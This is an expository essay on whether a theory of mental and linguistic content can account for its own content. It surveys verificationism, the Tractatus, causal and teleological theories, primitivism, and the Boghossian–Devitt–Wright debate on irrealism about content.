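# Can a theory of content account for its own content? Circularity, recursion and the search for a foundation

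## What a theory of content says, and why it must cover its own sentences

A theory of content is meant to explain how words, sentences and thoughts come to be about things. The word "horse" is about horses. The sentence "There is a horse in the field" is true or false according to what is in the field, and a person can think about horses that are miles away or long dead. Most physical objects, such as pebbles, are not about anything, and neither is the ink in a printed word, considered only as ink. Philosophers of language and of mind both study what makes the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, current interest in one large group of theories, which hold that thoughts are about things because those things cause them, owes much to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe.

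Unlike most theories, a theory of content has the property it explains, because its sentences have content. If the theory is fully general, it must therefore cover itself. Some philosophers think this is a harmless consequence of generality, and others think it defeats any attempt to explain content.

### The basic terms

A representation is anything that has content, such as a word, a map, a belief or perhaps a pattern of activity in a brain. Theorists distinguish its physical form, which they call the vehicle, from its content. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan illustrates the distinction with a machine that adds. The machine's physical states are the vehicles, and an observer can pair them with numbers so that the states for two numbers always lead to the state for their sum. Egan remarks that such pairings are easy to find, since they require only a mapping. Most theorists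 therefore look for a stronger relation between a vehicle and what it represents.

Content is what a representation is about, or what it represents as being so. Content allows a representation to be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Reference is a narrower notion, the relation between a word or concept and what it stands for. The word "horse", for example, refers to horses. Words such as "refers", "means", "true" and "is about" are semantic terms.

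Suppose that on a dark night a farmer sees a cow and calls it a horse. This is a mistake only because her word still refers to horses, whatever prompted her to use it. Smoke is a sign of fire, and the rings in a stump are a sign of the tree's age, but neither sign can be false. Many theorists think the capacity to be wrong separates content proper from natural signs, and simple causal theories have trouble explaining it.

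A theory of content has to state what makes "horse" refer to horses, whereas a dictionary only pairs words with their meanings. Stich observes in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* that philosophers usually look for necessary and sufficient conditions for a mental state to have a given content, and that their critics look for counterexamples.

### Two demands on a theory

Philosophers commonly ask two things of such a theory: that it be general, and that it explain content without using semantic or mental terms.

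A theory of content must be general to explain anything. Jerry Fodor, a leading advocate of causal theories, sometimes wrote that he would be satisfied with conditions merely sufficient for one thing to be about another. Stich replies that these are far too easy to supply. For example, if something is Fodor's most recent utterance of "Maria Callas", then it represents Maria Callas. Stich offers to produce any number of similar conditions, but none of them explains anything because none applies to other words.

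The ban on semantic and mental terms is meant to stop a theorist from explaining meaning by aboutness and aboutness by meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Paul Grice's account of what speakers mean as a theory that breaks the ban. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in her audience through their recognition of that intention. This may be correct, but an intention already has content, and Grice did not explain where that content comes from. Fodor wanted an explanation because he thought physicists would never list aboutness among the ultimate properties of things: "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else."

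Not everyone accepts this second demand. Boghossian objects in *Naturalizing Content* that Fodor's reasoning assumes a property is real only if it rests on the properties physics recognises, and that there is no obvious argument for this assumption. Stich thinks the demand is deeply misguided. The demand for generality has fewer opponents, and it is the one that requires a theory of content to account for its own content, whether or not the theory is also reductive.

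### How generality leads to self-application

Put schematically, a theory of reference has this form:

x refers to y if and only if x stands in relation R to y.

The theorist fills in R. Perhaps it is some causal relation, so that "horse" refers to horses because horses, in suitable conditions, cause people to use the word. Now the theorist has used a word of her own, "R", and has used it to refer to a relation. If the theory holds for every word, it holds for this one:

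"R" refers to R if and only if "R" stands in relation R to R.

Price (1998) points out in *Ramsey, Reference and Reductionism* that the schema makes the theorist's intended claim only if her word "R" stands in relation R to that relation. On the causal version, the right sort of causation must connect her phrase for the causal relation to that same sort of causation. Otherwise, she has stated a different theory or none at all.

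The theorist can't avoid the question by narrowing the theory's scope. Causal theorists often apply their theory first to thoughts, and suppose that words in public languages such as English get their content in some further way. But the theorist's sentences then depend for their content on her thoughts, including a thought about R, and the theory applies to that thought directly.

Nothing so far is paradoxical. A grammar of English written in English is similar, since its rules apply to its own sentences, and no one considers that a flaw.

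### Three questions and three kinds of circle

Whether a theory of content can account for itself is a run-together version of several questions, which can have different answers.

Determination concerns whether the theory's own words have content, and the right content. This depends on how the words are connected to the world, regardless of what anyone knows about the connection. "Horse" referred to horses long before there were theories of reference. Expressibility concerns whether the theorist can state, in the theory's own language and without contradiction, that its words have that content. Contradiction is a real risk because a language in which one can call any sentence true or untrue is liable to contain the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Validation concerns whether the theory gives anyone grounds to believe that its words have the content it needs them to have.

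The sentences in a grammar of English written in English may well be grammatical, and the grammarian can say so in the preface. But a reader who suspects that the book's rules are wrong learns very little by checking its sentences against those rules.

A definition is circular if the word being defined appears in the explanation. Price's example is the claim that reference is whatever the word "reference" refers to. He compares it to identifying a number as the solution of x = 2x/2, which every number satisfies. The schema above does not have this fault, because "refers" appears only on the left-hand side and the right-hand side uses "R" instead.

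An explanation is circular if it explains one thing by another that already depends on it. Pelletier and Linsky (2018), in *Verification*, trace a complaint of circularity against the doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it. Isaiah Berlin stated the complaint most clearly in 1939: one must know what a sentence means before one can think of ways to verify it. Someone who wants to check "That colourful butterfly used to be an ugly brown pupa", for example, traces the butterfly's history rather than inspecting the colour of a nearby wall. Pelletier and Linsky argue that she knows to do this because she already understands the sentence. Berlin thought the objection weaker than it looked, because understanding a sentence may simply be knowing how one would look for the state of affairs it describes. Pelletier and Linsky find this unconvincing, because someone who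 did not understand the sentence could not tell which circumstances were relevant.

Whether the schema is circular as an explanation depends on R. If R is a causal relation, "horse" stands in it to horses because of facts about horses and speakers, and those facts don't depend on the theory being meaningful. The risk of circularity is greater if R is a relation of judgement or interpretation, because judgements already have content.

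A justification is circular if the support for a claim counts as support only when the claim is true. Price imagines a university notice, Policy 22, which states that a policy statement is official if and only if it carries the university's seal. Policy 22 carries the seal, but this gives no reason to believe it is official, because the rule about seals has authority only if Policy 22 is official. A theory that passes its own test of reference may be circular in the same way.

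### Two general theories that failed their own test

Applying a theory to itself can cause more serious problems. Bartlett (1982), in *Referential Consistency as a Criterion of Meaning*, complained that past criteria of meaning were often not meaningful by their own standards. The most famous case is the verification principle, a central doctrine of the logical positivists in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s.

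Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) gave English readers their standard version of the verification principle. It holds that a sentence states a fact, for a given person, only if that person knows what observations would lead him to accept it as true or reject it as false. Ayer exempted tautologies, which are true by virtue of the meanings of their words, and called all other sentences that fail the test literally senseless. One of his examples was a remark by the idealist F. H. Bradley about whether the Absolute enters into evolution and progress. But no observation seems to count for or against the verification principle itself. The principle also does not seem true by virtue of its words, since people who call some untestable sentence meaningful do not seem to be misusing "meaningful". By its own standard, then, the principle has no literal meaning. Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism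 and (Some of) its Discontents*, calls this the "self-refutation" objection and notes that, if it holds, the whole verificationist idea is incoherent.

The positivist A. J. Ayer answered in 1946 that he wanted the verification principle to be taken as a definition, not an empirical hypothesis. He did not think the definition arbitrary, because he held that people cannot understand a statement that fails the test in the way they understand scientific hypotheses or everyday remarks. But he granted that anyone was free to adopt a different criterion, and that metaphysicians were unlikely to give way. Rudolf Carnap, the most influential of the Vienna group, had already gone further in 1936, preferring to present empiricism as "a proposal or requirement" about which sentences to admit into the language of science. A proposal is neither true nor false, so a test for statements does not apply to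 it.

Carnap's reply meets the charge of inconsistency, but it also changes what the principle is for. Uebel distinguishes a theory of what meaning consists in from a criterion for deciding which sentences are meaningful, two doctrines that critics tend to merge. On his account, Carnap held only the criterion from 1935 and let truth conditions (the conditions under which a sentence is true) settle what a sentence means. A rule for admitting sentences need not explain what gives them their content, so the reply rescues a principle that is no longer a theory of content. The reply is much less useful to Moritz Schlick, who continued to equate meaning with the method of verification.

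Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) contains a different theory, though it is easy to confuse with verificationism. Uebel points out that even Carnap mistakenly found verificationism in it. In the *Tractatus*, a proposition is a picture. Its names stand for objects, and the way the names are combined represents a way the objects might be combined. Since the objects might or might not be combined that way, any proposition with a sense could have been true and could have been false. But "A proposition is a picture of reality" is meant to hold for every possible proposition, so it does not picture one possible arrangement of objects and rule out another. Wittgenstein saw this consequence, and at 6.54 he calls his own propositions nonsensical and compares them to a ladder that the reader must throw away after climbing it.

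Ayer had insisted that he did not need to talk nonsense to show that metaphysics was nonsense. Wittgenstein's defenders have to explain how talking nonsense could achieve anything. On the older reading, the propositions of the *Tractatus* try and fail to state something that is nonetheless so, and that shows itself in the working of ordinary language. A reader would then have to learn something definite from sentences without content, and Wittgenstein's friend Frank Ramsey objected that what one cannot say one cannot whistle either. Cora Diamond and James Conant, who favour what they call a resolute reading, take 6.54 literally. They argue that Wittgenstein had no theory of content to convey, and that the book is an exercise in finding out that what looked like a theory was not one. This removes the contradiction but leaves no theory. Bertrand Russell had suggested another solution in his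 introduction to the book, in which the theory of one language is stated in a second language, the theory of the second in a third, and so on without end. The theory is then meaningful but no longer general, since no language in the series contains an account of itself.

### Five views

Philosophers have taken five main approaches to building a theory of content that applies to itself, or to doing without one. On the reductive view, a natural relation, such as a causal one, fixes all content, including that of the theory's own words. Primitivists hold that content is real and that nobody can explain it in more basic terms or coherently deny it. On the constitutive view, content depends on judgement or interpretation, and the same is true of the theorist's own judgements about content. Defenders of the recursive view let the rules for content apply to their own results, provided that the process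 has a definite outcome. That outcome can come from a base clause, which assigns some values outright, or from a fixed point, which is an assignment that the rules return unchanged. The use-first view starts from people's talk of meaning and reference, and explains what that talk does for them without assuming that there is a relation for it to describe.

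## The reductive view: a natural relation fixes all content, including the theory's own

Reductive theorists answer the puzzle about self-application by applying their theory to its own terms. If "horse" refers to horses because of some natural relation between horses and people's use of the word, then that relation fixes what the word refers to whether or not anyone has a theory of it. Likewise, the theorist's words "cause" and "function" refer to causes and functions if they stand in the right relation to them. A physiologist who lectures on breathing doesn't need a separate account of her own breathing. If the theorist's words needed a separate account, the main account would not be general.

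Hilary Putnam objected that any description of the relation only adds more words whose reference must be fixed. Reductive theorists reply that the relation fixes reference by holding, whether or not anyone describes it. They still have to say which relation it is, and the candidates have all had trouble explaining how a representation can be mistaken.

### Causes and the problem of error

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the appeal of causal theories. Judy has an identical twin, Trudy, and a photograph of Judy resembles both of them equally. It is still a photograph of Judy, because Judy was in front of the camera.

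Causal theorists usually start from thoughts, so they suppose that thinkers have mental symbols, perhaps patterns of firing in the brain, and that a symbol refers to whatever regularly causes it. In Fred Dretske's 1981 version, which uses the notion of information, a state indicates a condition if the probability that the condition holds is one, given the state and certain background circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Dretske's original analysis mentioned background knowledge. Knowledge already has content, so he had to revise the analysis before he could use it to explain content.

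A state cannot indicate what is not so, which leaves no room for error. When the farmer mistook a cow for a horse, the cause of her symbol was a cow on a dark night. Such cows regularly cause the symbol, so on the simple causal theory it refers to horses or cows, and she has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arises without mistakes, because thoughts of dogs have causes that the word "dog" does not refer to. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs, and an electrode in the right place might do the same. Every dog that a person sees affects her through an image on her retina.

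According to *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989), a solution must supply a property M that belongs to all and only a speaker's dispositions to use a word correctly, and that the theorist can specify without semantic or mental terms. Agreement with other speakers won't serve as M, because if one person mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, 17,000 people just like her can make the same mistake.

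Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) is an attempt to find M in the causes themselves. It covers only symbols for natural kinds. According to the theory, such a symbol refers to the kind that is most efficient at causing it. Suppose a thinker meets one kind six times and it sets off the symbol four times, while she meets a second kind three times and it sets off the symbol every time. The symbol refers to the second kind, although the first has caused it more often, and the four uses caused by the first kind are mistakes.

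### Functions

The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure. Whether the column is a thermometer or a pressure gauge depends on its function, which comes from the people who make or use it. Functional theorists, who call their approach teleosemantics, want to draw the same distinction for brain states, but they can't appeal to anyone's purposes, because purposes have content. They appeal to natural selection instead. On Karen Neander's 1991 definition, roughly, a trait's function is to do whatever it did in an organism's ancestors that helped them survive and reproduce, and so led selection to favour it. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that can't secrete any still has that function. The definition therefore allows a trait to fail at its function, much as a belief can fail to be true, without mentioning beliefs.

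In Dretske's later theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He allowed states to acquire such functions through learning, and Fodor argued that this step presupposes content. Suppose a child learns a symbol by seeing dogs, the training ends, and the next day a fox triggers the symbol. Dretske wants to count this as a mistake. But a fox would also have triggered the symbol the day before, so the training fits "dog or fox" as well as it fits "dog". The teacher presumably intended the child to learn "dog", but appealing to that intention leaves content unexplained, as Grice's appeal to speakers' intentions does.

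Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain a signal's content by what its receivers do with it, rather than by what causes it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* describes monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true when the hearers' response would help them survive, so the three calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes. If a falling branch startles a monkey into giving the leopard call, the call still represents leopards, and it is false.

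Later theorists have combined these ideas in different ways. Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) returns to the producer of the signal. On this account, a sensory state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to by producing that state. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows functions to come from learning as well as natural selection. On his account, a state represents whatever it correlates with or structurally corresponds to, provided that this relation explains how the system performs its functions.

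### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor came to reject every theory that explains a symbol's content by describing circumstances in which only the right things cause the symbol. He argued that thoughts arise in too many ways for this to work, often without any error. Someone thinking about horses may go on to think about cows, and the second thought is about cows even though no cow caused it.

He proposed to rank the causes instead. A symbol "X" refers to Xs if three conditions hold. First, it is a law that Xs cause "X"s. Second, anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, whereas Xs would cause "X"s even if the other things didn't. Third, this dependence holds at a single time, so breaking the first law would break the others at once. The third condition excludes conditioning, in which a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier. Without that condition, salivation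 might refer to food. In the farmer's case, cows on dark nights cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, whereas horses would cause them even if cows didn't. So "horse" refers to horses, and applying it to a cow is a mistake.

The conditions contain no semantic words, but critics in the 1990s asked why anything should satisfy them. If a group of neurons fires when a person sees a dog, for example, why should a fox's power to make them fire depend on a dog's power to do so? The natural answer is that the firing means "dog" and a fox can look like a dog, but Fodor can't give that answer because he wants to derive the meaning from the dependence. An electrode would probably make the neurons fire even if dogs didn't, in which case the second condition fails.

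### Neil's "horse", the magpie and the currawong

Boghossian argued in 1989 that this kind of circle is unavoidable for dispositional theories, which identify what a person means with some of her dispositions to use a word. He counts causal theories among them. His example is Neil, whose mental symbol "horse" means horse, but who also applies it to horsey-looking cows on dark nights. A dispositional theorist has to explain why the cows don't count. The usual strategy is to find optimal circumstances, O, in which Neil cannot misidentify what is in front of him, and to say that his symbol refers to whatever he would apply it to in O. For any thinker S and concept R, the theorist needs this to be true:

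O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

The conditions O must rule out mistakes, and the theorist must describe them without semantic or mental terms. Boghossian argues that no description can meet both requirements.

The obstacle is that people form beliefs in the light of their other beliefs. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks "Lo, a magpie". His eyes and the light may both be good. He may believe that there are only magpies in the area, or that magpies look just like that, or that the Pope is always right and has said that this bird is a magpie. Endlessly many sets of beliefs could lead him from seeing a currawong to thinking of a magpie, and O must rule out all of them. But to rule out the belief that there are only magpies nearby, the theorist must say in natural terms what it is to have a belief with that content. If she could say that, she would already have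 a reductive theory and would not need O.

In *Naturalizing Content* (1991), Boghossian added an argument about validation. Suppose that some O excludes all the interfering beliefs. To establish this, a theorist would have to show that O excludes every item on an endless list, and she would need natural conditions for each item. She could have the right theory and never be able to know it. A reductive theorist may be able to accept this, since Neil's word could refer to horses for reasons that nobody can confirm. The 1989 argument is more serious, because if it is sound, she has no theory to confirm.

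O could exclude beliefs without listing them by specifying a thinker too young or too simple to have any theories about birds, but such a thinker probably can't recognise magpies either. Robert Cummins argued in 1997 that people detect most kinds of thing by using what they know about them, for instance that dogs have fur and tails. If he is right, the background knowledge that lets Neil recognise a magpie is the same sort of thing as the background belief that misleads him, and O can't remove one and leave the other.

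Another reply compares idealised minds to ideal gases. Saul Kripke objected that nobody can tell what a person would say under wildly idealised conditions. Fodor answered that physicists know the volume of ideal gases would vary inversely with pressure, even though nobody knows everything that would be true of such gases, and Boghossian accepts this answer. By analogy, we could say that Neil applies "horse" only to horses when nothing interferes. But physicists can describe an ideal gas, as molecules that take up no room and don't attract one another, without mentioning the law that it obeys, and nobody has a comparable description of a mind in which no belief interferes.

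### Do reductive theories need error-free circumstances?

The argument from background beliefs therefore works against any theory that requires O, including functional theories on which a symbol refers to whatever causes it when the perceptual system works properly. Even then, a person can have false beliefs about currawongs. But Rupert's theory is based on comparing success rates and does not require a situation in which the rate is perfect.

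Boghossian thinks that asymmetric dependence does tacitly rely on error-free circumstances. Suppose that horses, cows and donkeys all cause "horse" thoughts, and that horses are the fundamental cause. This seems to mean that in the nearest possible world where only one kind of thing causes "horse" thoughts, that kind is horses. Fodor might try to do without a horses-only world by requiring only that horses and cows cause the thoughts in some worlds, that horses and donkeys cause them in others, and that cows or donkeys cause them in no world without horses. But then, Boghossian argues, nothing makes horses the fundamental cause rather than the compound "horses and cows, or horses and donkeys".

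Fodor replied in 1991, as Rønning recounts in *Naturalizing Meaning* (2008), that laws which hold only "other things being equal" don't combine in this way. Horses may cause "horse" thoughts by law, and so may cows, without any law linking the compound "horse or cow" to those thoughts, and only a lawful cause is a candidate for reference. Rønning finds the reply puzzling, because Fodor seems to have ruled out his only alternative to a horses-only world. But if the compound is not a lawful cause, horses are the only lawful cause that all these worlds share, so Fodor doesn't need the horses-only world. Boghossian needs just one symbol that is lawfully caused by a compound of this kind. He thinks there are obviously plenty, but he doesn't give an example.

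The measure of nearness is a bigger problem for Fodor. Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that people can't ordinarily tell from water but that has a different chemical make-up. People who came across it would call it "water", wrongly, because "water" refers to H2O. Fodor must therefore show that a world in which only H2O causes "water" thoughts is nearer than one in which only XYZ does. He says that reaching either world requires making the liquids distinguishable, but reaching the XYZ world also requires changing people's intention to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as their local samples.

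Boghossian answers that the physical changes may differ greatly in size. Perhaps a tiny change to nasal tissue would give XYZ an unmistakable stench, while only a large change would make H2O equally easy to detect. The XYZ world could then be nearer in purely physical terms. Fodor can restore the right order by giving extra weight to changes of intention, but that introduces a mental term into his theory.

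Boghossian also imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from H2O only in ways that show up inside black holes, where nobody could survive to observe them. If lakes and rivers contained traces of ABC, it would sometimes cause "water" thoughts, and no accessible circumstance would separate its effects from those of H2O. Fodor's theory would then count ABC as water, although it seems to be an impurity, like fool's gold in a sample of gold. Rønning doubts that a substance undetectable in principle makes sense as a physical possibility. Even so, the example shows that a theory based on what thinkers respond to will have trouble separating things that they can't tell apart.

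Millikan's and Papineau's theories escape the magpie argument as it stands, because they do not use a signal's causes to fix its content. In 1989 Boghossian declined to say whether Millikan's theory was of the kind he was attacking. But background beliefs cause a similar difficulty when a theory fixes content by the responses a belief produces. Unlike an alarm call, the belief that there is a magpie in the garden has no single standard response. A birdwatcher may reach for her binoculars, while a gardener with seedlings may run out to shoo the bird away. Which response is appropriate depends on the thinker's other beliefs and desires, so a functional theorist has to account for many contents together, without assuming any of them.

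Some critics think functions are the wrong sort of fact to fix content. Kripke argued that meaning settles how a speaker should use a word, whereas a disposition settles only how she will use it. Boghossian does not regard this as decisive, because a natural account of how a thinker's mechanisms work when they function properly might supply the standard. Papineau rejects the demand for such a standard. In his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), he remarks that even if natural selection shaped human knuckles for hitting people, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hit people. On his view, a theory of content can explain what makes a belief true without using any "ought", and people ought to aim at true beliefs only when, and because, truth has moral value or they want it.

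### How the theories apply to their own words

On a causal theory, the word "cause" must stand in the right causal relation to causation in order to refer to it. But causation is present whenever anyone says anything, so "cause" can't refer to it merely because the two occur together. Rupert faces a similar problem with the heart, which contributes to every thought a person has. He answers that the heart contributes to too many symbols to be the most efficient cause of any one of them, but by that reasoning "cause" would not refer to causation. A theorist might reply that people learn the word from striking cases, such as one billiard ball knocking another, but people would presumably respond in the same way to a regular sequence of events with no causation in it. The problem about ABC therefore arises for the causal theorist's own term "cause".

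Her other words raise a different difficulty. Fodor's conditions contain "if", "not" and "all", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists usually don't try to explain logical and mathematical words by causes, since negation isn't an object anyone could encounter. They claim only to give sufficient conditions for content, so "not" could get its content in some other way, perhaps from its role in reasoning. This concession is sensible, but it means that Fodor's theory doesn't fully explain the content of the sentence that states it. The theory may also fail to explain thoughts about themselves. Todd Buras argued in 2009 that "This thought is false" is about itself and that nothing causes itself, so the thought can't be about its own cause. Causal theorists can answer that a whole thought gets its content from its parts, but they would still have to explain how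 one of those parts, "this", refers to the thought.

Functional theorists can account for the content of "function" without supposing that evolution gave anyone an innate concept of it. Millikan allows that selection can act on cultural items as well as genes, and that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that produces it, while Papineau and Dretske appeal to learning. Suppose that physicians kept using "function" because it served them well, for instance because they did better when they acted on the belief that the heart's function is to pump blood. They need not have heard of natural selection, just as people could refer to water before they knew any chemistry. The account is not circular, because the history that gives the word its content does not depend on the functional theory.

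Two different facts about hearts could explain why the word "function" proved useful. Neander takes a function to be an effect that selection favoured, while Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to the workings of a larger system. Selection favoured pumping, and pumping also contributes to the life of the body, so the physicians' success fits both accounts. If "function" refers to contributions, then "Content depends on function" states a different theory from the one Neander intended. She could object to Cummins's account that a damaged organ still has a function even when it doesn't perform it and so contributes nothing. Some supporters of that account reply that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction, and others explain malfunction as departure from the statistical norm.

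### The state of the programme

Artiga observes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that indeterminacy of this sort is one of the most prominent objections to reductive theories. The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. Selection favoured the frog's response, but it is hard to say whether the frog represents a small dark thing, a fly or food. Artiga argues that existing accounts cannot settle the matter, and develops a version of functional theory intended to do so. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, instead uses function to explain why a state represents at all, causal history to explain what it is about, and structural similarity to explain how it represents that thing.

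Other critics doubt that functions yield content of any kind. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that teleosemantics explains only a relation between an organism and its surroundings that falls short of content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection depends on two requirements. Content must be able to be true or false, and it must be able to present a thing in one way rather than another, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet differently. The objection succeeds only if a functional theory has to meet both requirements.

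No reductive theory has won general agreement, and the more exact ones cover less. Rupert's covers representations of natural kinds, Neander's 2017 theory covers sensory and perceptual states, and Shea's covers brain processing below the level of a person's beliefs. None of the three applies to the sentences that state it. A reductive theorist can reasonably hope to extend one of them to beliefs and then to words, but until someone does, the claim that a natural relation fixes the content of the theory's own words is a prediction.

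## The primitivist view: content can be neither denied nor reduced

Reductive theorists haven't yet found a natural relation that fixes all content. Primitivists agree with them that content is real, but think they never will find one. Boghossian defends a version of primitivism that he calls robust realism. It holds that judgements about meaning are factual, so "'Horse' means horse" is true or false in the same way as "Horses have four legs". It also holds that facts about meaning are irreducible and, unlike facts about what is fashionable, don't depend on anyone's judgement.

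Primitivism has little trouble when applied to itself. A primitivist doesn't propose a relation R that gives words their content, so nobody can ask whether her word "R" stands in relation R to that relation. She holds that her sentences have content, as other people's do, but doesn't claim to know what gives it to them. Her view avoids the problem by explaining very little, and a critic could call that giving up. But primitivists also use self-application as an argument against people who deny that there is content, since stating that denial seems to require a sentence with content.

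### Two ways to deny that there is content

Saul Kripke gave the best-known reason for denying content in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has never worked out 68 + 57. By "+" she may mean addition, which gives 125, or quaddition, a function that matches addition in every sum she has done so far but gives 5 for this one. Kripke considers her past sums, her experiences and her dispositions to answer, and finds nothing in them that makes it true that she means addition rather than quaddition. Recalling a thought about how to use "+" doesn't help, because the sceptic can ask what gave that thought its content. Kripke concludes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that there is no fact about what she means.

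A philosopher who accepts this conclusion is an irrealist about content, and can treat ordinary sentences about meaning in two ways. An error theorist holds that all sentences about content make false claims, just as "Agnes is a witch" makes a false claim about Agnes because nobody is a witch. A non-factualist holds that sentences about meaning don't state facts at all, but have some use like the one Ayer found for moral words. He thought that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and that adding "wrongly" is like using a peculiar tone of horror.

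Boghossian argued in "The Status of Content" (1990) that both positions contradict themselves. He thought content was at its core a truth condition, so he tested both on sentences such as "'Snow is white' has the truth condition that snow is white".

Applied to these sentences, the error thesis is:

All sentences of the form "S has the truth condition that p" are false.

If this is so, no sentence has a truth condition. But a sentence is false only if it has a truth condition that the world doesn't meet. A string of nonsense syllables has no truth condition, so it is not false. Littlejohn (2009) writes in *Content and Justification* that, on this view, sentences that attribute truth conditions both have and lack them. The error thesis about witches avoids this problem, because "Agnes is a witch" can be false even if there are no witches.

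Non-factualism takes longer to refute. Boghossian thinks that a non-factualist about content must make two claims:

1. The predicate "has the truth condition that p" does not refer to a property.
2. Sentences of the form "S has the truth condition that p" do not have truth conditions.

But the two claims need different notions of truth. Claim 2 denies that certain meaningful declarative sentences have truth conditions, and a deflationist can't say this. On the deflationary view, to call a sentence true is just to assert it, so any meaningful declarative sentence has a truth condition. "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if stealing is wrong, whatever one thinks about morals. So to make claim 2, the non-factualist needs a robust notion of truth, on which "true" refers to a real property that some declarative sentences are not candidates for.

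Claim 1 rules that notion out. "Snow is white" is true partly because of the colour of snow and partly because the sentence has the truth condition that snow is white. If there is no fact about the sentence's truth condition, there is no fact about whether it is true, even though there is still a fact about what colour snow is. So "true" does not refer to a real property after all, and the non-factualist has contradicted herself.

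Non-factualism about content applies to every sentence, because if there are no facts about truth conditions, then no sentence of physics has a robust truth condition, and neither does the statement of non-factualism. The philosopher Crispin Wright suspected in 1984 that this was already incoherent. The conclusion does not depend on his being right. In 1989 Boghossian couldn't see why a non-factualist should not accept the result and say that people may properly assert her thesis even though it doesn't state a fact. On his diagnosis, content is special because irrealists about any subject rely on assumptions about truth that an irrealist about content has to give up.

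### Devitt's reply

Michael Devitt thinks the evidence strongly favours the existence of content, but in *Transcendentalism about Content* (1990) he objects to the attempt to establish it without evidence. He begins with a crude version of this attempt, which he says is common in conversation. The denier sincerely says "There are no beliefs", so she believes that there are no beliefs, so there is at least one belief. The inference from what she sincerely says to what she believes begs the question, because she rejects the whole practice of describing people, including herself, as having beliefs.

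The denier must then describe herself in some other way. Devitt thinks she needs a very strong argument against ordinary talk of beliefs and meanings, since many scientific theories use it too. He thinks she also needs a replacement theory that describes, explains and predicts what people do when they speak and think, without mentioning truth or reference. This theory would have to distinguish speech from gibberish and cover the denier's own speech. Devitt doesn't think anyone has come close to supplying one, which in his view makes denial implausible but not incoherent.

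Devitt thinks that Boghossian's argument makes the same mistake as the crude one, though less obviously. It states the error thesis using the word "false", which someone who rejects truth conditions need not do. If her replacement theory is about which observations confirm or disconfirm a sentence, she will say that all sentences of the form "S has the truth condition that p" are disconfirmed. This requires those sentences to be open to confirmation and disconfirmation, which she accepts, but not to have truth conditions. She can treat non-factualism in the same way. Ayer explained the meaning of "You stole that money" by how people verify it, and his point about "wrongly" was that it adds nothing for them to verify. Neither claim needs robust truth conditions.

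Devitt thinks that someone who denies robust truth conditions can still use the word "false" if she uses it in the deflationary way. Her thesis is then that sentences of the form "S has robust truth conditions" are deflationarily false, which amounts to saying that no sentence has robust truth conditions. This is not a contradiction, because she denies only that the sentences she calls false have robust truth conditions. They still have deflationary ones, as all declarative sentences do.

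### Boghossian's answer

Boghossian replied later in 1990, in "The Status of Content Revisited". According to Devitt and Rey's *Transcending Transcendentalism* (1991), he accepted Devitt's criticism of his argument against the deflationary error thesis as "strictly correct". But he accused Devitt of a "master confusion" about the rest. Devitt had treated the error thesis and non-factualism as extra theories about language, which someone who denies content could replace with other theories. Boghossian had meant them as ways of stating the denial itself, and he quoted irrealists who stated it that way, such as Stich, who had written that the predicate "is a belief that p" does not correspond to a property.

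He also gave a new argument, which does not depend on how the denier expresses herself. If she thinks that no sentence has robust truth conditions, she must think that the sentence "S has the robust truth condition that p" has none. If she thinks that no predicate robustly refers to a property, she must think that the predicate in that sentence does not. These two conclusions are the claims of non-factualism, so she is committed to both even if she never states either. Boghossian had already argued that the two claims conflict.

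Devitt and Rey agree that she is committed to both claims but deny that the claims conflict. Devitt had conceded in passing in 1990 that they did, but later withdrew the concession as careless. When an atheist says that nothing is divine, nobody infers that "divine" refers to a property that things might have had. In the same way, a person can say that no sentence is robustly true without implying that "robustly true" refers to a property. Boghossian was entitled to conclude that claim 2 uses a robust notion of truth, but not that the notion refers to a property.

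This reply seems right about someone who denies robust truth across the board. Boghossian's argument has more force against someone like Ayer, who contrasts ethics with chemistry and so needs chemistry to have something that ethics lacks. A non-factualist about content alone wants a similar contrast, since she thinks that sentences about snow state facts and sentences about meaning do not. But Boghossian showed that her non-factualism extends to sentences about snow, so she has to either give up the contrast and deny robust truth altogether or find another way to draw the contrast.

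### Wright's assessment

Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, describes another way of drawing it. He is concerned with philosophers who want to keep talking about beliefs and meanings but think this talk doesn't describe anything real. He accepts both halves of Boghossian's argument and questions whether their conclusions conflict.

Suppose we keep "true" for sentences that represent how things really are, and call a sentence "correct" if it meets its own field's standards for proper assertion. "That joke is funny" might be correct without being true. The non-factualist says that sentences about truth conditions are correct at best. It follows, by Boghossian's own reasoning, that "'Snow is white' is true" is also correct at best. It also follows that true sentences differ from merely correct ones. These two results conflict only if that difference must itself be stated by true sentences.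 Boghossian never argues for that assumption, and the non-factualist has to reject it anyway. Whether a sentence is true or merely correct depends on the kind of content it has, and on her view no sentence about content is more than correct. So she can consistently say that "Chemistry states facts and semantics does not" is itself only correct.

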